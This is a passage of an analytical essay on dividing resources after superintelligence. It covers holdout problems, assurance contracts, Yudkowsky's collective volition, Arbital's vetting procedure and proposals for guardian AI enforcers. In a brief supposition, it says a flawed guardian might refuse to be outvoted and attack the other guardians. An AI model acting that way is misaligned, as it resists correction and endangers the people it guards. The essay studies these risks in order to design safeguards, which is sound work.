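Even if everyone receives the same price, people can gain by exaggerating when their own figures affect that price, although Krier argues that nobody would. Suppose three residents would accept 5, 6 and 10 units, and a developer would pay up to 15 to each. If all must agree, the price has to be at least 10. The third resident could raise everyone's price to 14 by claiming to need that much. Faster negotiation doesn't remove the problem, because Mailath and Postlewaite's result depends on people knowing their own valuations better than anyone else does. AI agents would also have to reveal those valuations truthfully when their owners might prefer them not to.

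Krier also proposes a regular fee based on the price a person demands. At 1 per cent, someone who claimed a home was worth $10 million would pay $100,000 a year. The fee would discourage bluffing, but it would charge Chandra most if she honestly thought no amount of money could replace her temple. She wanted her own share so that other people could not put a price on it.

Taxes don't need everyone's consent. If a tax made Ana, Ben and Chandra each spend all 40 units on research, each would end up with 60, and nobody could hold out. But the tax collector has to know how much people value research, and people have a reason to lie about it. One solution is the Groves–Clarke mechanism, in which each person reports how much they would gain or lose from a project. If the total is not negative, the project goes ahead and each person receives a payment equal to the sum of everyone else's answers.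 Telling the truth is then in each person's interest, because their own gain plus the payment equals the gain to the whole group. These payments can be very large, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. In the research example, each person would gain 20 from the project and have to receive another 40, so the payments would total 120 units, as much as all the land they started with.

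A tax can also force people to pay for things they oppose. If Chandra believes that some research is sinful, whoever decides to fund it must weigh her objection against the benefits to Ana and Ben, which again means aggregating their values. Forethought still prefers a government with the power to tax, because it doubts that voluntary contracts can work for large numbers of people.

Under an assurance contract, people contribute only if enough others sign. This works well with three holders, because if the contract requires all three signatures, refusing leaves everyone with 40 units and signing gives everyone a chance at 60. If a contract requires the signatures of a thousand holders, and each has a 99 per cent chance of signing, the chance that all of them sign is 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 0.004 per cent.

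If a contract to fund a shared good needs only 90 per cent of people to sign, one person's mistake won't make it fail, but people may refuse in the hope that enough others will sign. When Forethought modelled a thousand people who each valued the shared good 1 per cent as much as their own projects, the contract succeeded about a third of the time. In another case, 100 million people could each gain $900 by giving up $1, yet the chance of success was 0.001 per cent. A small payment to those who signed a failed contract would help little, because people refuse mainly in the hope that it will succeed without them.

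Forethought describes a way to cheat even if superintelligence could predict exactly who would sign the contract. Before anyone offers it, Ana could alter her own mind so that she no longer cared about the shared good. The organisers would leave her out because she would refuse, and the others would pay for what she had originally wanted. If everyone did this, nobody would be left to pay. The organisers could promise to include everybody who had ever cared about the good, but people might race to alter their minds before that promise was made.

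Physical separation doesn't require anyone to reveal their preferences. In Coase's example, a fence around the farmer's land costs $9 a year. A rancher who is liable for crop damage will pay for the fence if he has four animals, which would otherwise destroy $10 worth of crops, but not if he has three. Similarly, Ana might pay for a strong barrier around a laboratory that makes self-copying machines but compensate her neighbours for a little dust.

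Over billions of years, the expansion of space will put distant galaxies out of one another's reach. This could protect the settlers in each galaxy from an accident in another, even one that spread at the speed of light. But settlers in different galaxies could then no longer share discoveries, visit friends or help one another.

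## What must still be decided together, and can division come first?

Before Ana, Ben and Chandra can govern their own land, someone has to decide that they are the holders, that each gets 40 units, and that none of them may release self-copying machines. No holder can make these decisions alone, because each decision also binds the other two. Yudkowsky argued in 2004 that, for this reason, an AI's builders should not start with division, even if humanity ought to end up with it.

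### Yudkowsky's one-way hatch

Yudkowsky was answering a natural objection to extrapolated volition. If people would want to follow a majority, their individual volitions could choose to do so, and everyone else could go their own way. So why risk a tyranny of the majority by starting with a collective decision? His answer has six steps:

1. An AI that serves each person's volition separately needs rules about who counts as an individual and how individuals may affect one another.
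2. The builders have to write these rules before the AI starts, and they may make mistakes.
3. The separate volitions have no way to rewrite the rules that separate them.
4. Any mistake in the rules would therefore last forever.
5. A collective process can change its own rules, and can even replace itself with separate volitions.
6. The builders should therefore start with a collective process.

He calls this "a one-way hatch", because a collective arrangement can turn into an individual one but not the other way around.

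*Collective Volition* (Yudkowsky, 2004), a message to the SL4 mailing list, explained how the process could replace itself. The AI would ask what humankind would decide, which covers more than what humankind would want. If people would decide to run some other program, the AI would treat that decision as its own. Humanity could therefore choose to give each person 40 units and leave no collective authority in place.

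In *What I Think, If Not Why* (2008), Yudkowsky describes himself as strongly individualistic and imagines a superintelligence that sets up a world with better rules, fades into the background, and vanishes when nobody needs it any more. But he thought he had no right to program his preference for such a world into an AI. The economist Robin Hanson replied that an AI devoted to a collective process would still carry out its builders' preference, and that many people would see the attempt to build it as an act of war. Yudkowsky answered that someone who splits a pie into three shares may be following a preference for fairness, but is not on the same moral level as someone who takes the whole pie. This answers the charge of selfishness well, but people who never agreed to the process might still fight it.

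### Infants, chimpanzees and the first electorate

Yudkowsky's main example of a question builders could get wrong is how to treat infants, whose own volitions may not aim at adulthood. He also asks about people with brain damage or Alzheimer's disease, whose volitions might not include what others would call rescue.

Humanity might require every mind to reach an acceptable state before letting it choose its own path. A six-year-old, for example, would first have to grow into an eighteen-year-old. Yudkowsky thinks that diverting infants from adulthood would be "following philosophy off a cliff", but he admits that people in the thirty-second century might see nothing wrong with it. He argues that builders who start with individual volition have already made the choice, because the AI would consider things outside the infant only if the infant's volition referred to them.

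The builders could give every infant a guardian with a duty to raise it. That would probably be a better rule, but it would be just as permanent if nobody could change it.

People also have to decide which beings count. Yudkowsky would start with the humans alive today and let them decide later whether to extend citizenship to chimpanzees. Arbital argues against including all mammals from the start because people can add animals later if they decide they should, whereas animals included at the start might have very strange extrapolated wishes and outvote humans. Animals, like the dead, also can't withdraw their support from the project. Young children can't either, but Arbital includes them because it would be unkind to ignore powerless people who will live in the resulting world.

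Under this approach, wrongly excluding someone is easier to correct than wrongly including them, but correcting an exclusion depends on the goodwill of those already included. If chimpanzees deserve a say but most humans never come to care, the chimpanzees will never get one.

People could also dispute giving every living human equal weight. A commenter on Arbital's page imagines a rich person who wants weights based on present influence, a traditionalist who wants to include everyone who has ever lived, and a parent of many children who wants to count future generations. The commenter adds that if the aim is to prevent conflict, each person should get enough influence to have no reason to fight. Equal weights would greatly reduce the influence of the researchers, investors and regulators whose cooperation the project needs.

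A vote can't settle who the members are, because somebody first has to decide who may vote. Whether the AI starts by dividing resources or with a collective process, its builders choose the first list of members.

### Adding an amendment procedure to a division

The holders could fix some mistakes in a division without an amendment. If the builders forgot about people born later, Ana, Ben and Chandra could each give up 10 units for them. But if the builders also mistakenly classified every transfer of land as theft, the enforcer would block these gifts even if all three holders wanted to make them.

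The builders could allow mistakes to be corrected by letting two-thirds of the holders change the rules that separate their shares. But a two-thirds vote combines many people's preferences into one decision that binds everybody, so the builders would be starting with division inside the shares and aggregation for the rules between them. Yudkowsky's argument therefore supports having some collective procedure from the beginning, but that procedure need not decide how people use their land.

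It is hard to choose how many votes a rule change should require. If a simple majority could change anything, Ana and Ben could vote to take 60 units each. Requiring unanimity would prevent that, but it would also let Ben block a ban on dog fights. The builders might require the affected holder's consent to change the size of a share, and a majority for everything else. But Ana and Ben could then leave Chandra all 40 of her units and still forbid her community to enforce its day of rest. The builders could also prevent any vote from changing that freedom, but a mistake in a rule that can't be changed would be permanent.

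Distance makes amendments slow. Andromeda, the nearest large galaxy, is about 2.5 million light years away, so a proposal from Earth would take about 2.5 million years to arrive. The votes would take as long to return, and the result as long again to reach Andromeda, for a total of about 7.5 million years. Settlers could vote separately in each galaxy, but the galaxies would then end up with different rules.

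Another way to limit mistakes is to divide only part of the resources at first. *Contra AI 2040 on permanent inequality* proposes allocating everything within 1,000 light years now and leaving each further 1,000-light-year shell to a later competition or civic process. According to the post, one option considered for *AI 2040* was to distribute 10 per cent of resources now, another 10 per cent in a century, another 10 per cent in a millennium, and so on.

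Suppose Ana, Ben and Chandra first divide 12 of their 120 units, taking 4 each, and then realise that a fourth person, Emil, had an equal claim. They can give him 30 of the remaining 108 units and take 26 each, so that all four end up with 30. If they had already divided everything, each of the three would have had to give up 10 units. But with later rounds still to come, people may again copy themselves to gain shares. The post's author suggested treating clones as one entity, but the holders would then have to decide again who counts.

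An agreement can also have an end date. *What projects today could most improve a post-AGI world?* describes how countries created Intelsat, an international satellite organisation, under interim agreements. After five years they began negotiating permanent ones, which came into force four years later. Countries other than the United States were more willing to join because the first agreements were temporary. A temporary division would need a rule for what happens if the holders fail to renew it. If existing shares continue, the largest holders have a reason to refuse any change.

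### Can a collective start go wrong for good?

Yudkowsky's claim that a collective process can choose division assumes that everyone can still take part when that choice is made. But he also thought it possible that 80 per cent of people would exclude the other 20 per cent. People excluded in the first round could not vote themselves back in, so starting collectively can also have irreversible results.

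Who is in danger depends on how the AI combines preferences. *A problem shared by many different alignment targets* considers an AI that rescales everyone's utility function to have a variance of 1 and then maximises the sum. This favours people who care intensely about a single option. Suppose there are 10,000 possible plans. Most people like half of them and dislike the rest, so after rescaling, a plan they like is worth 2 more to them than one they dislike. Bob wants exactly one plan and is indifferent among the others. His rescaled utility for that plan is about 100 higher than for any other, so he can outvote 49 people. With a million plans, he could outvote 499.

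Builders could check the result before it takes effect. Yudkowsky considers appointing a "Last Judge", who would look at the predicted outcome and could approve or reject it but not change it. He would allow the builders about three attempts with different collective processes, which he equates to 1.6 bits (log₂ 3) of influence over the future. He thinks they should be extremely reluctant to make sixteen attempts, which would give them 4 bits. The judge might, however, reject a good future merely because it looks shocking today.

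Arbital describes a more elaborate version:

1. The AI extrapolates everyone's volition.
2. It extrapolates the volition of the project's contributors, who may accept or reject the result but not edit it.
3. If they reject it, the AI repeats the extrapolation without the parts of people's decision-making that would ignore everyone else's welfare if they had unchecked power.
4. The contributors vote again, and if they reject this result too, the AI shuts down.

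This could prevent a majority from legalising the abuse of created minds. But the contributors' votes would be weighted by their contribution, so the protection depends on the values of people who were able to help build the AI.

In *A problem with the most recently published version of CEV*, Cederborg suggests limiting preferences about other people. This would help Chandra resist someone's wish to punish her, but it might not protect her from Ana's wish for 120 units of wilderness, which would displace her even though the wish isn't about her.

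Dividing first would protect Chandra better, because she would have her 40 units before anyone could vote to exclude her. But it would protect only the minorities that the builders recognise as holders. If the builders gave the land to Chandra's community as a whole, Dina would have no share of her own, and neither would any minds that Ben created.

Yudkowsky accepts that minorities may lose out, and that he may be in one. If he later found that he belonged to a libertarian 5 per cent and had thrown away the one chance to free humanity, he would still consider that "better than being dead". Someone who fears exclusion more than a badly drafted rule could reasonably choose differently. A compromise would guarantee each person 10 units at the start and leave the other 90 to a collective process. Chandra could not then lose everything, and a mistake in the guarantee would affect only a quarter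 of the land.

The computer scientist Bill Hibbard argued in *Critique of the SIAI Collective Volition Theory* (2005) that the extrapolation would probably not converge, since an AI can predict only a range of possible futures and the same volition may not hold in all of them. He was not defending individual volition, but his objection affects Yudkowsky's argument. If the process reaches no decision, it cannot produce a decision to divide resources either, and nothing stops other groups from building a different AI in the meantime.

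Hibbard also objected to planning for a "final" state of humanity, because history suggests that further progress is always possible. He preferred continuing interaction between people and the AI. His objection applies more strongly to a permanent division of resources than to Yudkowsky's proposal, because Yudkowsky did not intend extrapolated volition to last forever. He hoped it would give humanity time to grow up.

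### Seven joint decisions

The decisions below arise in roughly this order, whichever scheme the builders choose.

| Decision | Methods that writers have proposed | Does this bring aggregation back? |
|---|---|---|
| Who counts | Start with all living humans, who may admit others later | Not for the first list, which the builders choose; yes for later additions |
| What to divide | All the mass of the Solar System, or only unowned resources in space | Yes, if people disagree about what already has an owner |
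| How large the shares are | Equal shares, an auction with equal budgets, or present wealth | Not in applying the rule, but people may have to vote on which rule to use |
| What holders may not do | A vote, or long reflection by a superintelligence | Yes, because one answer binds everybody |
| Who enforces the limits | One AI over all the shares, or a guardian AI in each colony | Yes, in choosing and instructing the enforcer |
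| Who settles disputes | A central authority, or bargaining between AI agents | Yes, whenever a judge has to interpret a vague rule |
| How to change the rules | Votes, later rounds of allocation, or agreements that expire | Yes, unless every change needs unanimous consent |

In most rows, people still have to aggregate their values, but over a much smaller range of questions than under a common plan. For example, Ana and Ben have to agree on whether dogs may fight, but not on how many trees to plant.

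People need a way to settle disputes even if the other rules are clear. The Federation of American Scientists' *One Small Step* (2023) asked which legal system a claimant in space could use against a rival who violated its territorial rights, and what would keep the conflict from turning military, and answered "none" to both. Holders might agree in advance on an arbitrator, but if the arbitrator has to decide whether Ana harms Ben by shading his greenhouses, the arbitrator is choosing between their interests.

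### An enforcer stronger than every holder

Bostrom and colleagues explain why someone might want a very powerful enforcer. Superintelligence could lead to weapons that are cheap, easy to build and able to destroy humanity. They therefore suggest it might be better for AI to develop in a way that gives some actor enough of an advantage to stabilise the world if necessary, for instance by monitoring a dangerous technology or controlling it centrally.

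The Sysop would be a single enforcer of this kind. Forethought would spread the work among the guardian AIs on interstellar probes, but each guardian would still have to be stronger than everyone else in its colony. It might need to watch every large factory, audit how people use computers, and check that any new superintelligence could not interfere with it. It would not let any probe leave without a copy of itself. It could also enforce contracts between distant holders, who might otherwise need millions of years to discover that they had been cheated.

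Forethought wants the guardians to prevent only a few disasters, such as wasteful races for resources, the destruction of the universe and enormous suffering. But the guardians would also accept new instructions from "legitimate authorities", for example after a vote to prohibit something else. Whoever controlled those instructions would control every share. An enforcer that accepted no new instructions would avoid this, but it could not respond if somebody discovered a new way to destroy the universe.

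So it also matters who sets up the enforcer. Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* argues for a coalition of democratic countries, because control of superintelligence by any single country would risk a world dictatorship. A coalition is less likely to serve one ruler, but people outside it would still live under an enforcer they had no part in choosing.

Having several enforcers creates other dangers. Guardians with the same design could all fail at once, as could AIs that run separate shares, but different designs make it more likely that at least one guardian will fail. If each of a hundred independent designs has a 1 per cent chance of a serious flaw, the chance that at least one is flawed is about 63 per cent. If one guardian failed, the colony it left unguarded might be able to destroy all the others.

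Putting three guardians of different designs in each colony, and requiring two to agree before they act, would reduce this risk. The chance that at least two of the three are flawed is

3 × 0.01² × 0.99 + 0.01³,

or about 0.03 per cent. But this assumes that the flaws are independent and that a flawed guardian will accept being outvoted. If it attacks the other two, the colony has a war between superintelligences. The commenter on *Should we make grand deals about post-AGI outcomes?* who preferred one joint superintelligence also thought that moral trade would be easier inside a single agent than between two.

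Forethought suggests that the guardians could switch themselves off once people have settled every reachable star and the expansion of space has separated the galaxies. A disaster in one galaxy could then no longer reach another. But minds that a cruel holder had created would lose their protection, so the guardians could not safely switch off while such holders remained.

Because of these dangers, Forethought's support is conditional, and it would probably oppose the plan if nobody can build a guardian that is guaranteed to enforce only a narrow set of rules. This condition is demanding, and every division that depends on a superintelligent enforcer should have to meet it.

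### Is a short list of rules easier to agree on?

A defender of division can accept that holders need some common rules and argue that people will agree more readily on a few prohibitions than on a plan for everything. For example, suppose 95 per cent of people accept each proposed rule, and objections to different rules are independent. About 77 per cent will then accept every rule on a list of five, but only about 8 per cent will accept every rule on a list of fifty.

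*Carving up the future* suggests that nearly everybody could agree to rule out immortal sadistic dictators, forcing people to live forever, a single stagnant culture everywhere, and designing minds to lie about whether they are suffering, but acknowledges that some of these objections may be less universal than they seem.

People may also agree on the wording of a rule, such as a ban on torture, but disagree about what it covers. A comment on *AI 2040 Plan A* notes that the scenario's discussion of torture raises the question of what counts as a bad experience. Each disputed case needs a decision, so a short list of rules could easily require many decisions.

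People might find it easier to agree on a method than on an answer. Arbital gives the example of two scientists who disagree about the mass of the electron. One believes it is 9.1 × 10⁻²⁸ grams and the other 9.1 × 10⁻³⁴. Neither would accept 9.1 × 10⁻³¹ as a compromise, but both might let an AI work out the answer from the evidence, especially if they don't know what it will conclude.

There may be no fact about how to combine people's values that holds whatever anyone believes, as there is about the electron's mass. Nate Soares's *Don't leave your fingerprints on the future* (2022) argues that whoever builds the first superintelligence should leave the choice of future to a process that allows moral growth, without locking in anyone's present opinions. A commenter objected that no procedure is neutral. Extrapolating the same people's values in different ways could give different results,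 so the builders' own values would influence which method they picked.

Someone else replied that people's conflicts mostly concern their own lives, that the universe has enough resources to let them live differently, and that they would probably come to agree on questions such as whether slavery is wrong. If that is right, a collective process would choose a lot of division, and the holders would need few common rules. But if people don't come to agree, even a few common rules could leave a minority living under rules it finds abhorrent.

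More time might help. Axios' *First look* (2026) reported that the AI Futures Project, the nonprofit behind *AI 2040*, wants to delay superintelligence until 2040 so that the world is ready for it. A quick agreement can be a bad sign. Columbus returned from his first voyage to the Americas in March 1493, and within 15 months Spain and Portugal had negotiated a line dividing the non-Christian world between them. They settled on this short rule without maps of the land, without agreeing that it was a new continent, and without asking the people who lived there.
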